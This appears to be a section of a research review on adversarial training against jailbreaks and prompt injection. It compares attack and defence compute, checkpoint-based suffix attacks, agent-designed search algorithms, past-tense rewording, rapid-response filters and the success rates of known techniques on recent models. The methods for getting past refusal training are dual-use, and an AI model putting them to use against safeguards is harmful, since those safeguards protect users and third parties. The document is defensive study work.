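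The slope describes what happens as both sides use more compute, but not how much each uses to begin with. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The table applies these percentages to the largest Pythia model, which has 11.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the times assume an A100 running at half its peak speed.

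| Task | Share of pretraining | Operations | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100% | $2.1\times10^{22}$ | about 4 years |
| Adversarial training | 0.001% | $2.1\times10^{17}$ | 22 minutes |
| Attack on one input | 0.0001% | $2.1\times10^{16}$ | 2.2 minutes |

The adversarial training took as much computation as ten attack attempts. Before it, an attacker needed two attempts per success on average, or about 4.5 minutes of computation. Afterwards, the attacker needed at least ten attempts, or 22 minutes. After two successes, attackers would have used more extra computation than the developer used for the training. A small amount of adversarial training was clearly worth the computation here, even though each further doubling of computation helps the developer less than it helps the attacker.

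An attacker can also search for longer instead of trying more inputs. Howe and colleagues model the success rate $\rho$ at attack compute $\kappa$ as

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. Returning from 10% to 50% means raising the odds of success from 1:9 to 1:1, which takes $9^{1/a}$ times as much compute. That is nine times as much if $a$ is 1 and three times as much if $a$ is 2.

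### What model size changes

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a word-length task, size made no difference.

With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more compute overall because each round took longer. The slopes stayed below 1, but attacking larger models took more compute relative to the compute the developer had used for training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

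That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 11.6 billion parameters. The experiments also did not include adversarial training of chat models, whose harmful answers can vary far more than a spam filter's wrong labels. However, Howe and colleagues note that training on continuous perturbations, which takes less compute, could change the slopes, so a developer might do better than these results suggest.

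Larger models were also more robust when the attacker moved the adversarial tokens. After training on suffixes, they kept most of their robustness when the tokens were placed 90% of the way through the text, while small models improved slowly or not at all against this attack. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. The attack still used GCG and the same kind of tokens, so an attacker could get around the training with only a small change to the search program.

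### Attackers with access to training checkpoints

An attacker who knows more about a model can search more effectively. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has copies of the model saved during its safety training. The attacker first finds a suffix that breaks the earliest copy, which is easy to break, then uses it as the starting point for the next copy, and so on until the finished model. R2D2 also reuses its old suffixes to make its search more effective.

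Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning it on ordinary data plus 2,000 examples of harmful requests with refusals. Standard GCG succeeded 56% of the time, and the version using 89 saved copies of the model succeeded 68% of the time. The average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.34 to 0.50. Some of the gain may come from extra searching, because standard GCG ran for 500 steps while the other attack could take up to 1,000 on each copy. The model's refusal training also included no adversarial suffixes.

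The effect was much larger in their prompt injection experiments, where they did match the number of steps. Against a Llama 3 model trained with SecAlign, standard GCG succeeded 12% of the time and the checkpoint attack 88%. Attackers may not need the developer's saved copies, which outsiders rarely have. When Yang and colleagues had only the original and final weights, they mixed the two in varying proportions to create 51 artificial copies, and the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts.

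Developers can train a model on the suffixes that a checkpoint attack finds. Further training on these suffixes lowered the success rate of a new checkpoint attack from 100% to 50% on 20 held-out prompts, while training on standard GCG suffixes lowered it only to 85%. The stronger attack produced better training data, but all the training and test prompts contained the same injected instruction, so the improvement may not extend to other instructions.

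### Search programs written by AI agents

Designing a stronger attack used to take an expert's time. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents did most of this work. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 published search methods, their results, and a program that scored new methods under a fixed compute budget. The agent repeatedly wrote a new version of the search algorithm, tested it and studied the result. It did not write attack prompts itself.

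The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that flags messages that break a safety policy. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful message as safe. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 held-out requests, and the best algorithm written by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 80%. A second, independent run reached 75%. The figures for the agent's runs may be slightly too high, because the researchers reported whichever version from each run scored highest on those same 40 requests.

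Each full attack was limited to $3\times10^{17}$ operations, or about half an hour on an A100 at half speed. Each development run tested 100 versions of the algorithm with $10^{15}$ operations apiece, in total about a third as much compute as one full attack, not counting the agent's thinking and writing.

The second target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, had been adversarially trained against prompt injection, not jailbreaks. The agents' best algorithms made it follow an injected instruction in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on smaller, unrelated models, using random strings as target outputs. The model was already highly vulnerable to the older methods, so the more important result is that an algorithm developed on other models worked on it without further changes.

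Neither experiment measured how well a chat model trained on jailbreak prompts would resist such an agent. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published ideas, and an agent that started with only GCG did far worse than one with the full collection. But even recombination is enough to make older robustness figures look too good. *Claudini* argues that new defences should withstand this kind of automated attack before anyone believes their results.

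### Does a higher attack cost protect a model?

Defenders can reply that a model does not have to be unbreakable. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that they should instead aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. *TRACE* (2026) measures progress towards this goal by dividing the average amount spent per target, $\bar b$, by the attack success rate:

$$\hat c=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}},\qquad \text{robustness index}=\frac{\hat c_{\text{defended}}}{\hat c_{\text{undefended}}}$$

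In Howe and colleagues' spam example, the success rate fell from 50% to below 10% on the same budget, so the index is at least 5. The cost estimates for R2D2 and MixAT imply a price of about $1.50 per A100-hour. At that price, the cost of one success rose from about 11 cents to 56 cents or more, a fivefold increase that matters little because the starting cost was so low.

In the Purple Problem, adversarial training made the search for a suffix much longer for Llama-IT but not for Vicuna. A suffix took 12 A100-hours on average and cost about $18, so one that took ten times as long would cost about $180. The new suffix for Llama-IT worked on 260 of the 285 test questions. Even at $180, that would be about 70 cents for each question it worked on.

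*TRACE* assumes that an attacker spends separately on each target, so its formula can overstate the cost when one prompt works on many requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its first estimate divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, and its second is for an attacker who needs only one. The second matters more to a developer because the first person to find a working prompt can share it with everyone else.

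A higher search cost also does little if a cheaper attack still works. If training raises the cost of a working suffix from $1 to $100 but a role-play prompt still works for $2, the attacker's cost has only doubled. This is a realistic concern because *Risk Under Pressure* found that larger models gained far more protection against gradient-based attacks than against cheap templates. Attackers can also switch to a wording the training did not cover.

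The defenders' argument is more convincing for a model available only through a company's service, because the company can limit the number of attempts and close suspicious accounts. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which attacks models through simulated conversations, limits on attempts protected stronger models considerably but weaker ones very little. For OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, most of the gain in attack success came between the 10th and the 50th attempt, so a limit of ten would have prevented much of it.

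Attackers can avoid limits on attempts by searching on a similar model whose weights are public. Yang and colleagues found a suffix on their own SecAlign-trained Llama 3 model and used it on Meta's separately trained version of Llama 3.1, where it worked on 63.9% of prompts without any further search. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models did not work on it at all. Limiting attempts therefore protects a company's model better if no closely related model is available to download.

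## How long training against a known prompt family holds

Attackers facing a model trained on suffixes or role play can reword the request in a way the training didn't cover instead of searching harder. This may take no computation. Until the developer trains on the new wordings too, the earlier training helps only as far as it generalizes to them.

### A change of tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a very small change, rewording harmful requests as questions about the past. For the limerick model, "How do I write a limerick?" would become "How did people write limericks in the 1990s?" They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to do the rewording. They sent each target model up to 20 versions of each of 100 requests and counted a request as broken if any version worked. They then repeated the test with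 the future tense.

| Model | Plain requests (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
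| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense version worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The choice of judge affects the results more, especially for R2D2, but both judges found a large increase on nearly every model. R2D2's training on constantly updated suffixes gave it no visible protection. Llama 3 8B did best, helped by a system prompt urging caution.

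The same study found that GPT-4o was much less vulnerable than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to GCG suffixes, an older attack, but more vulnerable to past-tense questions, which require no search. According to the Llama 3 judge, GCG suffixes computed on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while past-tense questions worked on 47% and 65%, respectively.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why the future tense worked less well. Developers may have included more hypothetical or future-oriented requests in their refusal data, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The past tense worked almost every time on hacking and fraud. It did worse on harassment and disinformation, where alarming words may reveal a harmful request in any tense. It also did worse when the attacker wanted a specific piece of writing. For example, a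 model asked about a limerick might explain the form without writing one.

Models that reason before answering were also vulnerable. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, two early models of this kind, gave harmful answers to 84% and 78% of the requests, according to the GPT-4 judge. In some cases the reasoning included a note that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. The answers were often less specific than other models', so these rates overstate how useful the answers would be to an attacker. OpenAI's filter in front of the models had the same weakness, blocking 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

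### What it took to close the gap

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They mixed in ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal, and varied the share of attack examples only by changing the number of these conversations. The harmless requests in the last column cover the same topics as the harmful ones.

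| Share of past-tense attacks | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples, at 5% of the training mix, were enough to stop the past-tense attack on requests the model had not trained on, but the model then refused more than a fifth of harmless requests. The 2% mix was a better compromise. It did better on both measures than Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of harmless requests and complied with 27% of harmful ones written in the past tense.

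The over-refusal may have been avoidable. The researchers added general conversations rather than harmless past-tense questions that resembled the attacks, although harmless prompts resembling attacks nearly eliminated false refusals in the WildJailbreak experiments. Their test set may also have understated the problem because it did not focus on history. A model that refused to explain how smugglers worked during Prohibition could still have scored well. They also did not test the fine-tuned models on the future tense or any other rewording, so the experiment shows how quickly a developer can patch one technique but not whether the patch helps against others.

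One suspected reason that models fail to refuse past-tense requests is that they represent different tenses differently, whereas they represent a sentence and its translation similarly. This would explain why refusal training in English carries over to some other languages. In *PAST2HARM* (2026), which applied past-tense rewording to models that handle images as well as text, changing the verbs by a fixed rule worked much less well than having a language model reword the request. This complicates the explanation, because it suggests that the historical framing probably matters more than the grammar.

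The technique still worked on some of these later models, though it succeeded within two queries on only 26% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. There is less evidence for newer text models. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that adversarially trained models still fail on past-tense requests, but they were citing the 2024 results.

### How far refusal spreads from the training examples

Suppose a developer trains the limerick model to refuse 47 requests disguised as schoolwork. It will probably refuse a 48th, but it might not refuse a request disguised as a legal document. In the seminar talk *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) described an experiment to measure how refusal changes with distance from the training examples. The experiment computes distance from the model's own embeddings of the prompts, after reducing the number of dimensions, so two prompts are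 close if the model represents them similarly.

From the more than 80,000 attacks in WildJailbreak, Wang picked 47 prompts with many close neighbours for training and another 2,999 at varied distances from them for testing. Wang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA. A few well-chosen prompts could cover many techniques if refusal falls off slowly with distance, but a developer needs examples of every technique if it falls off steeply. One pipeline produced all of these attacks, so the experiment cannot show whether refusal would extend to GCG suffixes or questions in the past tense.

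Two methods have produced encouraging results across families. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, instead of fine-tuning it in the ordinary way. Its researchers trained separate versions on different kinds of harmful prompt:

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected, on average | Over-refusal rate |
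|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The choice of family made almost no difference, and training on plain requests alone was enough. This is surprising because in the WildJailbreak experiments, a model trained only on plain requests complied with more than half of the disguised ones. The training method may explain the difference, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. An average can also hide one technique that still works.

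*Snare* (2026) trained models specifically against suffix attacks, but the training also protected them against other attacks. Average success rates fell from 38% to 4% for human-written jailbreaks, from 41% to 8% for attacks that exploit sentence structure, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR.

All of these test attacks were public before the researchers designed their defences, which makes the tests easier than what a deployed model faces. The past-tense study comes closer to real conditions because it tested a new, simple rewording on models that developers had already finished. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds broke on different jailbreaks. A developer who measures how far refusal spreads in one training run may therefore get a different result from the next.

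### Multiplying a few observed attacks

If training does not protect against new techniques, a developer can try to respond quickly when one appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response* with six techniques, including PAIR, Crescendo and requests written in cipher. The defender sees one or a few successful examples of each. A language model then summarizes the technique in an example and applies it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per technique. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation.

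Five defences used the generated attacks, along with ordinary user prompts. The most effective one fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a separate model that checks each prompt before the chat model receives it. Another trained a small classifier on embeddings, a third had a language model write text-matching rules, and a fourth showed the guard model similar attacks as examples. The last added protective text to the user's prompt. None of them changed the chat model's weights, so the experiment is evidence about filters and about producing training data quickly, but only indirect evidence about adversarial training of the chat model.

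After training on one example of each technique, the fine-tuned filter cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% for unseen variants. An attack that had worked on half of all requests would then work on 0.2% and 3.2% of them, respectively. Refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly, but this test favoured the filter because its training included prompts from the same collection of chats.

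Proliferation lowered the attack success rate. Across both kinds of test, the rate was 12% when the filter trained on repeated copies of the one observed example, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated examples. The quality of the model that generated the examples mattered less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

The unseen variants were new versions of techniques the defender had already seen. One replaced a letter-shifting cipher with Morse code, and another hid the request in a paragraph instead of a table. The 93.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how the defence would perform against a seventh technique. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks that evade it.

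The benchmark measures speed in examples, not hours. In practice, a developer must first notice that someone has broken the model, then retrain it, test the fix and release it. Peng and colleagues point out that people had publicly broken several new defences within hours of their release. A quick response is most useful when misuse takes many conversations, or when people try a new jailbreak on something minor first. It is not enough if one answer can do serious damage.

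The past-tense experiment suggests that a developer could train the chat model on such data too, since 394 variations on 50 requests were enough to block that technique. But retraining could change how the model answers other users, whereas a developer can replace a filter without changing the model. Developers have other fixes too. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a weakness that its researchers reported to Anthropic, whose next model no longer let users turn off its reasoning. That change blocks most uses of the attack, though the researchers could not tell whether their report had prompted it.

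### Known techniques against current models

Some old techniques work much less often on newer models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, GCG suffixes worked 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. However, an attack called Adaptive succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 on 12% of single attempts, and on 44% of requests when the attacker could use all the allowed tries.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. Static obfuscation here means fixed disguises, such as ciphers, encodings and ready-made role-play templates.

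| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Static obfuscation had almost stopped working. Franco tried six disguises on each request. Even if every success came from a different request, the disguises broke only about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8. TAP, which revises its prompts based on the target's responses, still got harmful answers to 10% to 12% of the prompts the models answered. Fable 5 had a lower overall rate mostly because it gave no response to many prompts.

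Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to persuade, although PAP had been published two years earlier. Part of the increase may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. But a stronger attacker should also have done much better with TAP, whose success rate among answered prompts rose only from 9.7% to 12.1%. On child-safety requests, TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A new release can therefore improve a model's protection in one area while weakening it in another.

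Fixed templates still work against other companies' models. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested old templates on two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. On average, at least one of eight templates that disguise a request as code worked on 91% of requests, and at least one of five cipher templates worked on 89%. DeepInception's nested stories worked on only 24%. These figures rely on a single judge, Llama Guard 4, and count a request as broken if any template works, so they are not directly comparable with Franco's. But the gap between 89% and less than 1% is probably too wide for scoring alone to explain.

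In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect when they applied 11 known attacks to eight open-weight models. Unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from the three smaller models, which averaged a rise of about 21 percentage points. Weighted equally, the five larger models were on average about as safe under attack as without it, and three of them gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, as R2D2 apparently did with suffixes, though errors by the judges could also explain the result.

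None of these tests can show which training caused the gains. An outside tester sees a finished product, and its developer may have changed the model's size, data, reasoning and filters since the last version. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models with the providers' filters on, because users encounter the models that way. An attack blocked in such a test may never have reached the trained model. If identically trained models can break on different jailbreaks, some differences between versions may also be due to chance. To isolate the effect of training on a prompt family, a developer would have to train several copies with that family and several without it, then attack both sets.

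### An endless chase or a rising cost?

The argument that training against known prompts is an endless chase starts with how easily attackers can switch techniques. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a single prompt to have GPT-3.5 Turbo reword harmful requests, and got harmful answers from all eight models in their main test, including GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. They argue that detecting harmful outputs seems easier than patching every input that could lead to one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports more broadly that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack searches rerun on trained models had also succeeded.

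Each patch can also increase over-refusal, as it did in the past-tense experiment. Deniz and colleagues found that stronger safety training was associated with more refusals of harmless requests. If each of 20 patches added two percentage points, the model would refuse an extra 40% of borderline requests. Harmless look-alikes might prevent this, but so far researchers have tested them on a broad mix of tactics at once, not on successive patches.

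Jailbreak techniques that developers have trained against have seldom regained their full effectiveness. Someone who copies an old suffix or encoding from the internet will usually fail against a strong current model, and such people may far outnumber those who can run a tree search. Developers can also easily generate a thousand variations of one observed attack for training, and a technique that took some ingenuity to invent may be useful for only a short time. Even incomplete generalization helps, because each family a developer covers leaves attackers fewer easy alternatives.

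Franco's results allow a rough estimate of how many more attempts an attacker now needs. Attempts divided by successes comes to about 590 static disguises per success against Opus 4.8 and 2,800 against Fable 5. An attacker who knows about persuasion would need only 33 rewordings for Opus 4.8 and 237 for Fable 5. A tree search would succeed about once in 12 runs against Opus 4.8 and once in 20 against Fable 5, although each run sends several prompts. Blocking nearly all static disguises therefore does little to hinder an informed attacker, but the rise from 33 to 237 rewordings is a real gain against a technique that takes little effort.

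That gain did not last. Against Fable 5.1 the figure was 13, lower than for either older model, though the newer attacker model makes the exact number uncertain. Patches may keep attacks harder, but only while the developer keeps the old attacks in its tests and training data. Franco therefore recommends testing every new version separately for each category of harm, instead of assuming it has inherited the last one's robustness.
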